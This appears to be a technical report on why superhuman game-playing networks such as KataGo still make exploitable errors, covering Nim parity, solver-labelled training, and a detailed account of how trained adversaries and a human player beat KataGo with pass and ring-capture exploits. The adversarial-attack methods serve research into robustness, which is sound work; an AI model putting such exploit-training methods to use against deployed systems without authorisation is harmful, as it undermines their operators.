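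In Go, life-and-death problems ask whether a surrounded group can survive. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches until it has a proof. To make this feasible, the program works out which part of the board affects the group and ignores moves elsewhere. It solved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known collection by the professional Cho Chikun, each within five minutes. For one problem, the book gives only one correct first move, but the program proved that another also works.

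The solver uses its own small network, which Shih and colleagues trained on such problems, to guide its search, and the proofs show where this network was wrong. Of the seven problems they examined closely, three involved a technique in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then plays back into the space they leave. In two of these three, the network at some point gave a value of 0.99 to the side that was losing. Shih and colleagues suggest that such shapes were too rare in its training. The search corrected the values after about 47,000 positions in one problem and 23,000 in the other. These cases show that a network can be almost certain and still be wrong, but they don't give an error rate, because an amateur 6-dan picked the seven problems for their interest. The network is also far smaller than KataGo's.

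### Nim and the parity rule

Nim is much simpler than Go, but AlphaZero's method does badly at it. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an impartial game, which means both players have the same moves available in every position, unlike in chess, where each player may move only their own pieces.

The rule for perfect play has been in print since 1901. Write the pile sizes in binary and count the 1s in each column. If every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise that player can win by making every column even. With piles of 3, 4 and 5:

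- 3 = 011
- 4 = 100
- 5 = 101

The left and right columns each contain two 1s, but the middle column has only one. Reducing the pile of 3 to 1 (001) removes that middle 1, so every column is even. The opponent must now change exactly one pile, which makes at least one column odd, and the first player can then make them all even again. This continues until the first player empties the board, where every count is zero.

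The rule depends on parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even, and parity is unusually hard for a neural network to learn from examples. If each pile has at most one counter, the player to move wins when the number of counters is odd. If one pile is hidden and is equally likely to be full or empty, the rest of the board gives no information about who is winning. Hiding one point in a Go position, by contrast, makes it only slightly harder to judge. Networks usually improve by finding and combining features that are each slightly informative, but parity has no such features.

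Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained a program of AlphaZero's type on Nim with five piles (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters), then added a sixth pile of 11 and a seventh of 13. These games have 3,840, 46,080 and 645,120 positions, far fewer than Go. The value network identified the winner in 90% of positions with five piles and a little over 60% with six. With seven, its accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from random guessing, and the policy network was hardly better than random either. Yet the program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions rose in all three games, although it eventually levelled off with seven piles. A program can therefore gain rating points against similarly weak opponents while learning almost nothing about correct play.

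Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent, and an expert if it plays correctly in every position that can arise. In this report's terms, a champion has zero exploitability. Their example is a pile of two counters beside 100 piles of one. The first player takes the whole pile of two. Every later move must take a single counter, so the first player wins by taking the last one, without knowing anything about parity. But someone who had memorised only this opening would not know what to do with a pile of two and an unfamiliar number of single counters. Zhou and Riis measure champions by Elo rating, which is too generous because a rating earned against old copies of a player is little evidence of how it would do against the best response.

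The five-pile program partly fit this pattern. It assigned 98% probability to the winning first move. With two counters gone from the pile of seven, it assigned 97% to a losing move, and only about nine of the more than 4 million visits in its search went to the one winning move.

Self-play does not correct this, partly because its early rounds produce many wrong labels. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier finding that even a modest share of wrong labels can prevent a network from learning parity any better than chance. If the value network is guessing, the search can't improve on the policy network, and the next round of training has no better moves to learn from. To separate the causes, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with lookup tables in the five-pile game. Policy accuracy roughly doubled, to about 80%, although the value table did no better than the value network had. They also changed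 the rules so that each player owned certain piles. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training.

This makes a good case that parity is the main obstacle, but only for one fairly small network with little training. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they have not shown that AlphaZero's method cannot master Nim. Networks can represent the rule. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network of only 4,323 parameters that encodes the rule directly in its weights, without learning it from play. The network makes no errors in the 512 positions with three piles of up to seven counters.

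Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, proves that a restricted class of networks, with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, cannot play perfectly on boards of every size from the current position alone. Showing the network the previous position as well can overcome this limit. If every column was even before the opponent moved, the network only has to find what that move changed and make every column even again. Riis stresses that these results concern what networks can represent and don't settle what training will find.

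### How far a solver's labels help

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (July 2026), Kong, Ram and Yu tested the same kind of training on two other games with exact solvers, Chomp and Connect Four. Chomp, like Nim, is impartial. Players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it together with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top left corner loses. Connect Four is closer to chess because each player has their own discs.

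Kong and colleagues trained each program three times, with 7,000 self-play games for Chomp and 14,000 for Connect Four. They then repeated the training with what they call auxiliary supervision, an extra loss term that rewarded the policy network for giving high probability to the solver's best moves. The search and the value targets stayed the same.

| Game | Training | Best moves in self-play | Games without an error | Best moves in random positions |
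|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | standard | 61% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | with solver's labels | 95% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | standard | 47% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | with solver's labels | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four | standard | 79% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | with solver's labels | 85% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |

On both of these Chomp boards, the standard program went wrong on the first move. It played perfectly on square boards in the games that Kong and colleagues recorded, but there the first player can win simply by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner and then mirroring the opponent. The solver's labels made a large difference in Chomp and a modest one in Connect Four. The Connect Four figures probably overstate the number of serious errors, because the solver ranks faster wins higher, so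 a slower winning move seems to count as a mistake. Showing the network earlier positions, as Riis recommends for Nim, did not help in Chomp, where one move can change a large part of the board.

The 10×11 result fits the distinction between champions and experts rather well. Trained with the solver's labels, the program played 60 games from the starting position without an error, yet it missed the best move in 6 of 35 random positions. Auxiliary supervision also needs a solver, and no solver exists for full-board Go.

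Kong and colleagues also checked how often the training labels are wrong. In 14% of the Connect Four positions where the player to move was losing, that player went on to win the self-play game because the opponent made a mistake.

### Whether such errors matter in practice

Many of these errors are harmless, either because they don't change the result or because the search corrects them before the program moves. A one-point mistake, for example, doesn't change the winner when the program is ten points ahead. In the simplified Go endgames where one move was clearly the most valuable, KataGo with 100 visits always chose a winning move, but it chose the most valuable one only 74% of the time. Training mainly on wins and losses does little to teach a program to prefer the most valuable winning move, and the difference hardly matters to anyone who only wants the program to win. Even a move that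 loses against perfect play usually does no harm if the opponent can't find the refutation.

The evidence on search is more mixed. Search removed more than 98% of the strong network's mistakes in four-piece chess endgames. Zhou and Riis also built a chess position that imitates a small game of Nim, in which Leela Chess Zero's policy network preferred a losing pawn move. Its value network correctly rated another move higher, and search corrected the choice after a few visits. But in a position from a real game against Stockfish, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after a million visits. Zhou and Riis say an older kind of search would find it almost at once. KataGo's failures in the Go endgames and the Nim program's failures also persisted after very long searches.

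The reason seems to be that the search depends on the same networks it is supposed to correct. Haque, Wei and Müller found that search repairs a bad policy when the value network is accurate, but that a short search can make a good policy worse when the value network is inaccurate. If the value network misjudges a family of positions, looking a few moves further ahead often leads only to more positions in that family.

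The reply also relies on averages. One error in 29,000 positions is negligible if positions come up at random, but an opponent who knows where the errors are will try to steer the game towards them. An error rate therefore does not measure how exploitable a program is. A program is exploitable if an opponent can force even one error, while errors in positions that its own moves always avoid do no harm, however many there are. None of the endgame tests shows whether an opponent can force the errors, because they start from positions that the researchers chose. The exploit against KataGo starts from an empty board and shows that a human amateur can lead the program into a mistake and punish it.

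## The cyclic-group exploit and what the network has learned wrongly

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether an opponent could force errors from KataGo in an ordinary game. They were inspired partly by a position that one of them had built by hand. Black can win it simply by connecting two of its groups whenever White plays between them, but when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. This was weak evidence about real games, because KataGo might never let an opponent reach such a position. The researchers therefore trained an opponent, the adversary, which had to start from an empty board and could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

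### How the adversary learns

As in the experiments of Timbers and colleagues, the adversary's training follows AlphaZero's loop, but the adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. The adversary trains only on its own moves, because training on KataGo's moves would teach it to imitate KataGo.

The search also had to change. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own policy network, because the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary's search instead draws a reply from KataGo's policy network whenever KataGo is to move. The attacker must therefore be able to run KataGo's network on any position, which anyone can do because KataGo is open source, but doesn't need to look at the network's parameters.

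This prediction is only exact when KataGo plays without search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of these points, but the adversary's search then takes roughly 4,096 times as much computation against a victim with 4,096 visits per move. Most of the experiments used the less accurate version, with 600 visits per move for the adversary.

The adversary's network is small, and one evaluation takes about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's takes. It starts with random parameters, so at first it loses almost every game. The same problem seems to be why the chess experiment of Timbers and colleagues failed. Wang and colleagues addressed it in two ways. They built on KataGo's software, so their network also predicts the score and the owner of each point, and it can learn from these even when it loses. They also made the victims harder to beat in stages. The adversary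 first played an early, weak KataGo network and moved on to a later one once it was winning more than half its games. In the longest run, after it could beat the latest network playing without search, the researchers raised the victim's visits step by step to 131,072.

With enough training, this method might produce a better Go player than KataGo, which would not count as an exploit. The researchers therefore looked for a circle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong humans, and humans beat the adversary.

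### The pass exploit and its patch

The first adversary took 20 GPU-days to train, about 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Its strategy was much the same as that of the opponent trained by Timbers and colleagues. The adversary takes one corner and leaves stones in the areas that KataGo surrounds. When both sides pass, these dead stones stay on the board. An empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones, so much of KataGo's territory doesn't count, while the adversary's corner counts in full.

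KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move it predicted, on average, a win by about 134 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86. The researchers had switched off KataGo's settings for human conventions, so it lost under rules that it had trained on and was set to use. This counters the suspicion some people had that KataGo was only following human manners by passing in a won position.

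A little search stops this attack. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), the first version of the work, reported a win rate above 50% against a nearly superhuman KataGo. When Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with settings closer to those of real matches, the adversary won only 15% of its games against KataGo with 8 visits per move, and none with 32 or more.

The researchers also wrote a patch that forbids KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. The adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. The patch hardly changed KataGo's strength in normal play, but it created a new weakness. In a standoff that Go players call seki, whoever plays first loses stones, so both players should leave it alone. The patched program sometimes has to play there because it is not allowed to pass. Another adversary learned to set up such standoffs,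 and it beat the patched KataGo but lost to the original.

### How the adversary captures a ring

The researchers then ran the whole training procedure again with the patched KataGo as the victim, and this produced the cyclic exploit. The new adversary played about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo had trained on. It used 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of KataGo's computation, mainly because the victims late in training searched so much. (Tseng and colleagues later estimated KataGo's training cost higher, which lowers the share to 10%.)

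The adversary settled on groups that close into a ring only about halfway through training. Early in training, it won by capturing groups whose liberties KataGo had misjudged, and the team's Go expert could find no pattern in these captures. It then learned to surround a large group with single stones that KataGo could have captured, and to take the whole group when KataGo did not detect that the group was running out of liberties.

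Wang and colleagues describe one game in detail. KataGo played Black with the patch and 1,600 visits per move.

1. White, the adversary, plays poor moves from the start. Before move 10, KataGo puts its own chances above 90%, and a strong human would also be happy with Black's position.
2. At move 20, White starts a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead. Elsewhere White stays close to the edges, which leaves the centre to Black.
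3. From move 74, White uses the dead-looking stones to begin an encirclement. Over more than a hundred moves, Black's stones in the top left form a loop around White's small group and connect back to themselves, while other white stones gradually close in on the loop from outside.
4. Until move 189, Black can still save the ring and win by a huge margin. The saving moves are simple, and someone who has played Go for a few months might find one. KataGo plays elsewhere.
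5. White's move 189 makes the capture unavoidable. The game lasts another 109 moves, but Black cannot recover from the loss.

KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of such a game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates change much more slowly and are less confident.

Strange play alone is not enough to beat KataGo like this. The researchers also tried simple programmed strategies, such as playing random moves around the edge or mirroring the opponent. The edge strategy won 45% of its games as White against the unpatched KataGo without search. None of the strategies worked well once KataGo had four visits per move, and they almost never beat the patched version, even when it played without search.

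The trained adversary did far better:

| KataGo's visits per move | Pass patch | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| no search | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | no | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | no | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | no | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are less precise because they come from only 50 games each. With 50 games, a win rate of 72% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 84%. But even 58% would be remarkable, since KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits, and ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

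The adversary did worse against one of KataGo's earliest and weakest networks. The team's expert thinks this network also failed to detect the trap, but it made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the ring.

### Why more search is not enough

More search does help. The expert examined ten games that KataGo had lost to an older version of the adversary and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. With the original 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions. It found a correct move in two with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, and eight with 500,000.

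The fully trained adversary had faced victims with much more search, and it had learned to set deeper traps. In 25 of the older games, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it. In 25 games that the final adversary won against KataGo with ten million visits, the average gap was 8.4 moves. The two extra moves matter because the number of possible continuations multiplies with each move, and the value network often detects the danger only just before the capture.

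The researchers also took five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits at its last chance to win. It still chose a losing move in all five.

The adversary's play is far from perfect. In each of ten games that it lost, it had built a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them it could have captured the ring, at once or on its next turn, but let KataGo escape. This is partly because the adversary's search models KataGo as playing without search. It sometimes predicts that KataGo will ignore the threat, so it delays the capture and KataGo defends.

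### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues ran the same adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Its search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so the predictions were often wrong.

These win rates are low, but an ordinary player of the adversary's strength should never win. In an online discussion, one of the researchers pointed out that winning 3.5% of games against the world's top player would normally imply a rating in the world's top 250. In the same discussion Wu, KataGo's developer, reported that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo badly misjudged the ring positions he gave them, as KataGo had. He expects that an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF would beat it consistently. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising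 Failure Modes* (2023), an account of the research by FAR AI, where several of the researchers work, adds the Chinese program FineArt to the list.

The attack also works without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and reduced them to a plan:

- build a small group and lure the program into surrounding it;
- surround the ring that results;
- make the capture certain before the program notices;
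- hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the KGS server, a KataGo bot run by someone outside the team. Pelrine also won games in which the bot received three, five and nine handicap stones, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the method against several top programs.

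The adversary plays Go badly. Tony Wang, a member of the team and a novice player, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. The researchers then put it on KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and was ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The project's page *Human games* notes that the adversary's search modelled Wang as KataGo, which was a flaw in the test. A better model of a human might have helped somewhat, but Wang and colleagues doubt that the adversary would have won many more games, because the attack transfers poorly even between different KataGo networks.

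### Whether the contest is fair

One participant in the online discussion objected to calling the result a human victory over KataGo. The participant argued that a program trained on millions of games against a perfect simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen might well find a way to beat him, but it would be doubtful whether the person who ran the program had beaten him. Another replied that preparing for an opponent with a computer is normal, and that nobody would object to using a refutation the computer had found.

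The objection is a good one if the question is whether KataGo or a human is the better player. KataGo could not change its play during a million games, while a person would probably become suspicious after losing the same way a few times. We also don't know how exploitable Carlsen is, because nobody can hold his play fixed and run the same experiment on him. People had used KataGo heavily for years without finding the attack, so access to the frozen network probably helped a great deal in finding it.

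It is much weaker as a defence of KataGo's play. Exploitability measures the result against an opponent fitted to one player, so access to that player is part of the test. Once the attack had been found, using it no longer required access. Pelrine needed only the game records, and the method also worked on programs that the adversary had never trained against. The type of mistake also weakens the defence, because KataGo lost a huge group that a beginner could have saved, rather than falling for a deep refutation that only a computer could have found. The equivalent in chess would be a simulator showing that Carlsen overlooks checkmate in one whenever the pawns form a particular shape.

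The result makes the word "superhuman" harder to use. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, now prefers "typically superhuman".

### Counting liberties around a ring

Wu's explanation for the mistake starts with the network's design. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all used convolutional networks. In a typical layer, each point on the board receives information only from itself and the eight points around it. Information about a distant stone has to pass from neighbour to neighbour, one step per layer.

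Wu suggests that the network learned to count a group's liberties by passing running totals along its stones. If a stone receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own, it passes a count of four to its western neighbour. Another total travels the opposite way, so each stone can add the totals from both sides. This works for any group that has ends or branches, but in a ring the totals can go round and count the same liberties again.

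The following example is an illustration of the idea, and nobody has found this exact rule inside KataGo. Take twelve connected stones with two liberties in total, one at stone 1 and one at stone 7. Let l_i be the number of liberties at stone i. In each layer, every stone updates two totals, which start at zero:

r_i = r_(i−1) + l_i

q_i = q_(i+1) + l_i

Its estimate for the whole group is r_(i−1) + l_i + q_(i+1).

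The stones first form an open chain. Stone 4 has no liberties of its own. It receives a count of 1 from stones 1 to 3 on one side and 1 from stones 5 to 12 on the other, so its estimate is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, which is correct. More layers do not change this estimate, because there are no further liberties beyond the ends of the chain.

Now close the chain into a ring, so that stone 12 touches stone 1. After 12 layers, each total has gone all the way round and contains both liberties, so stone 4's estimate is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4. Every further circuit adds another four:

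| Layers | Estimate in the open chain | Estimate in the ring | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 24 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 36 | 2 | 12 | 2 |

A group that the opponent can capture with two more moves now looks as safe as one with twelve liberties. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked had 40 blocks of layers, enough for information to travel around a ring this size several times.

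To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already included. This would take more of its capacity and is presumably harder to learn. Wu compares the network's failure to a common programming error, in which code explores a set of connections without recording where it has been. Such code works on a tree but fails on anything with a loop.

In normal play, the simpler rule is almost always good enough. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are very common, and a few layers can cover the whole shape. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. He is more than 70% confident that this combination of convolution and rare examples is the main reason for the mistake, even if the details are wrong.

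KataGo doesn't have to work out every liberty count itself. Wang and colleagues mention that a conventional algorithm supplies liberty counts as an input, because Go programs sometimes failed to see that an opponent could capture a very large group. A miscount of the liberties now on the board therefore would not explain much. If Wu is right, the error presumably lies in what the network computes from those counts, such as how safe a group will be several moves later.

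### Evidence from edited positions

The best evidence for Wu's hypothesis comes from small changes to positions that KataGo misjudged. Wu edited these positions so that the large group no longer linked back to itself, while the smaller group inside remained surrounded. In many cases the misjudgement disappeared, whether most of the large group's liberties were outside it or shared with the group inside.

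Another participant suggested that rings might not be the full explanation, because KataGo can solve ordinary life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this ability supports his view, since the program handles interior liberties well unless a large ring is present.

Wang and colleagues made similar comparisons and also looked inside the network. They built pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, only one of which had a complete ring. In one hand-built pair, the score, the liberties, the fate of every group and the best next moves were all the same, but KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This rules out the explanation that breaking the ring just makes the position easier to play.

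The researchers then compared activations, the numbers that each layer passes on to the next. Each layer of this network has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board. Up to layer 25, the activations for the two positions were fairly similar. At layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels stood out when the researchers kept the position fixed and compared this network with a later one that had trained on ring positions.

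Two further comparisons make it less likely that these channels respond to just any small change. The difference was weaker when the ring was alive and in no danger. Moving a stone produced no unusual difference in those channels when the ring was broken in both positions.

This is good evidence that the network treats a large closed loop as something special. It is only indirect evidence for double counting, because the researchers did not identify what the channels compute. They also warn that layer 26 may show the effect of a mistake made in an earlier layer. The retrained network's activations start to diverge from the older network's around layer 16, and diverge more clearly from layer 21.

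### Networks without convolution

If convolution is the cause, a network that can combine information from the whole board at once should do better. Wu thought that such a network might do better or might have the same problem. Tseng and colleagues tested the idea with a vision transformer. Their network divides the board into two-by-two-point patches, and in each layer every patch can draw information directly from every other patch. They kept KataGo's inputs and outputs and trained the network by self-play in much the same way.

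The project's page *Vision transformer* estimates the resulting program's rating at 3877 with 32,768 visits per move, comparable to the strongest professionals and just short of superhuman. It also describes three games against professionals with 65,536 visits. The program beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan, but lost to Ryan Li, a 4-dan, after misplaying a complicated opening pattern called the flying dagger. It won a rematch after Li agreed to avoid that pattern. Other Go programs have had trouble with the same opening, and KataGo plays it better only because its training includes positions added by hand.

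The transformer had the ring weakness too. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer with 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at that setting with a ring attack. Tseng and colleagues found that the transformer misjudged rings even on an 11×11 board.

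Training the adversary took 2,632 GPU-days in total, compared with 563 for the transformer it attacked. Most of that was the original training against KataGo. The additional training took about 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the compute used to train the transformer. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that transformers can be exploited with little compute, but it does show that replacing convolution does not remove the weakness.

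Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause, which goes a little too far if it means that convolution plays no part. The two kinds of network could make similar mistakes for different reasons. A transformer can also learn a shortcut that works in nearly all its training games and fails on large rings. The result is evidence against Wu's account of messages between neighbours as a general explanation, but not against his point that rings are too rare in training. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, but they leave open whether a much deeper transformer or some other design would solve the problem.

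Mixing convolutional and transformer blocks has given more encouraging results. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju and colleagues, 2025) describes ResTNet, which alternates the two. A ten-block version and a purely convolutional network with the same number of blocks each played the original adversary from 24 openings in which the ring was already on the board, with 30 games per opening. The adversary's attack succeeded in 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against ResTNet. ResTNet was also better at predicting who would own the stones in the ring, and it recognised the outcome of ladders 80% of the time, compared with 59% for the convolutional network.

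These figures suggest that a mixed network recognises large patterns better, but they don't show that it is robust. Ju and colleagues did not train the adversary further against ResTNet. Such training raised the adversary's win rate against the vision transformer from 2.5% to 78%, even with far more search for the victim. The test also started with the ring in place, so it can't show whether an opponent could lure ResTNet into forming one from an empty board.

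The ResTNet experiment also suggests that a network can misjudge rings without ever having played against itself. Self-play on the full board required too much computation, so both networks learned from a million games between strong human players. The convolutional network still lost most of its games from the ring openings, perhaps because large rings are rare in human games too. Some of those losses may reflect ordinary weakness, since the network was fairly small and the positions were already dangerous.

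KataGo gained transformer networks in mid-2026, but nobody seems to have published a test of them against ring attacks. Such a test would need an adversary trained against the new networks, since a low win rate for the old adversary would be only weak evidence that they resist these attacks.

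## Why self-play seldom reaches the positions that expose it

KataGo had played 56.6 million games against itself when Wang and colleagues attacked it, yet it could not tell when a large ring was in danger. One explanation is that self-play rarely produced such positions, and that this is a consequence of perfect information. The argument has four steps:

1. A perfect-information game has an optimal strategy without randomness, so nothing rewards varied play.
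2. Training therefore concentrates on a narrow set of lines.
3. Positions off those lines yield few training examples, so errors there persist.
4. An opponent chooses half the moves and can steer the game towards those positions.

Steps 3 and 4 hold up fairly well, with some qualifications. The link from perfect information to narrow play is much weaker.

### How play becomes narrow

Perfect information removes one reason for a program to vary its play. A correct move in Go is still correct when the opponent expects it, so a program loses nothing by opening the same way in every game.

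But a program could vary its play without giving up a win, since many positions have several winning moves and it could pick among them at random. Its play narrows mostly because of the training loop. If the value network rates one of two equally good moves slightly higher, perhaps by chance, the search gives that move more visits. Training then raises the move's probability, and the next search visits it even more. AlphaGo Zero's games narrowed further after the opening, because it then played only the most visited move, which turned a 60–40 split in visits into a nearly 100–0 split in moves played. Noise at the root of the search only partly counteracts this narrowing.

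The first games of a training run are far more varied than later ones because the network still plays almost at random, but it seems to forget some of what it learns from them. The Go program that Timbers and colleagues attacked lost by passing on a nearly full board. Their best guess is that such boards had come up only at the very start of self-play, and that the program had since forgotten that passing there loses.

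### How often a rare line comes up

Suppose a trap needs ten particular moves from the attacker, and self-play picks each of them with probability p when the occasion arises. In N games the trap should come up N · p^10 times. For the 21 million Go games of AlphaZero's 2017 run, this gives:

| Probability of each move | Chance per game | Expected occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.000002 |
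| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.002 |
| 18.5% | 1 in 21 million | 1 |
| 30% | 1 in 170,000 | 120 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 20,500 |

Playing more games would hardly help in the first row, because the program would need about 500,000 times as many to meet the trap once on average. Raising each probability from 5% to 30% multiplies the expected number of encounters with the trap by 60 million.

The calculation underestimates how often self-play would reach the trap. It treats the ten choices as independent, but a player who has started a plan will often find the plan's later moves more attractive. It also counts only one exact sequence, although most attacks work in many places and move orders. With a million variants, even the 5% trap would come up about twice.

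Wu estimates that large, unsafe rings occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so KataGo's training could have included up to 57,000 such games. The true number may be far lower, but self-play probably produced some rings. It would much more rarely have produced a ring that an opponent was patiently surrounding from outside.

### Why the errors persist

After the opening, almost every position in a Go game is new to the network, but it judges most of them well because what it learned from other positions carries over. Rarity alone therefore cannot explain an error. Errors arise when a rule that works in ordinary positions gives the wrong answer in a rare kind of position, as the suspected liberty-counting error does. They can also arise where positions are not rare. The program that Zhou and Riis trained on Nim could not identify the winner in a game with only 645,120 positions.

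Self-play can also confirm an error when the position does come up. Say a ring is lost against correct play, but the copy attacking it misses the capture nine times out of ten. If the rest of the game depends on the ring, 90% of the training labels will show its owner winning. A value network that gives the owner a 90% chance of winning predicts self-play results accurately but is badly wrong about the minimax value. Black lost 40% of KataGo's games against itself from the hand-built position that Black should win, so 40% of the labels from those games would have been wrong. More games would not help much until one of the copies learned to punish the mistake.

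### How an opponent gets there

The two copies in self-play share a value network. If the network overrates one player's chances in a position, it underrates the other's, so the copy playing the other side will try to avoid that position. Self-play should therefore tend to miss the positions with the largest errors. The same problem would arise in games with hidden information if both copies misjudged a hidden card in the same way.

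An outside opponent is willing to play moves that KataGo rates as poor. A ring attack starts from a small group that looks dead, so a copy of KataGo playing White would rate the plan as hopeless, while the copy playing Black would readily surround the group. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that playing only against an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may discourage exploration and leave a program with a way of judging groups that fails on rings.

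In the ten-move trap, the attacker plays the ten moves every time, so success depends only on the program's replies. If the program gives the required reply 80% of the time at each step, the attacker completes the trap in 11% of games. In self-play, where the program plays each attacking move only 5% of the time, the same sequence would occur about once in 100 trillion games.

An opponent can only partly steer the game, because the program chooses half of the moves. One old trick against Go programs, copying each of their moves on the opposite side of the board, occasionally wins. Wang and colleagues point out that it is unreliable, because the program has most of the game in which it may happen to play a good move that also breaks the symmetry. They also expect self-play to have removed most exploits that are easy to discover. The ring attack is different because the moves KataGo favors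 lead it into the ring.

### Replaying a won game

A fixed program that plays without randomness has a weakness that is easier to exploit. Anyone who beats it once can win again by repeating the same moves, because the program will give the same replies. This works even if the first win came from luck or from a stronger program's play. Every deterministic player that ever loses a game it should have won is therefore completely exploitable in theory. This is presumably why Timbers and colleagues say that exploitability has no meaningful interpretation against a deterministic opponent in these games.

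A little randomness in a program's move choices can stop it from repeating a game. If it has a 99% chance of repeating its earlier choice at each of 100 moves, it repeats the whole game 37% of the time. At 95% per move, this falls to 0.6%. Small timing differences between parallel search threads can unintentionally have a similar effect.

Randomness of this kind does not stop the ring attack. Wang and colleagues stress that the attack needs no exact sequence of moves or board position, and that a person can learn it as a strategy. Pelrine's wins against both KataGo and Leela Zero, which chooses different moves, support this. A general exploit shows that the program misjudges a family of positions and that an opponent can reach them repeatedly, whereas a replayed win shows only that it made a mistake in one game.

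### What theory guarantees

Some forms of self-play provably lead to a safe strategy. The oldest is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. In each round, both players choose a best response to the average of the other's past play. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that in two-player zero-sum games these averages approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. In these games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the minimax value against any opponent, so its exploitability is zero.

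Responding to the opponent's average strategy matters. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), a thesis on game-playing algorithms, shows that responding only to the latest strategy can fail even with perfect information. Suppose the first player moves left or right, and the second player has one winning and one losing reply to each move.

1. The first player goes left. The second player learns the winning reply to left. Its reply to right makes no difference for now, so it may be the losing one.
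2. The first player switches to right and wins.
3. The second player learns the winning reply to right, but its reply to left no longer matters and may become the losing one.
4. The first player goes back to left, and the cycle starts again.

Each player keeps finding a best response to the other's current strategy, yet the second player's strategy always includes a losing reply to some move. Fictitious play avoids this because the second player responds to the first player's average strategy, which includes both left and right, and so has to answer both correctly.

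The thesis also says that responding to the latest strategy does work if the best responses are correct in every position, including those that the opponent currently avoids. This is because play becomes correct in positions one move from the end after the first round of learning, in positions two moves from the end after the next, and so on back to the start. This guarantee holds only for perfect-information games, so in theory self-play is easier to repair in those games. But a program like AlphaZero cannot meet the condition, because it mostly learns from positions that its own copies reach.

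AlphaZero does not meet the conditions of fictitious play either. It always plays against its latest network, and a copy of a network is far from a best response to it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) describes a variant of fictitious play that allows approximate best responses and has similar guarantees. But a copy of KataGo wins only about half its games against KataGo, whereas a good approximation to the best response would win nearly every time, as the ring adversary does.

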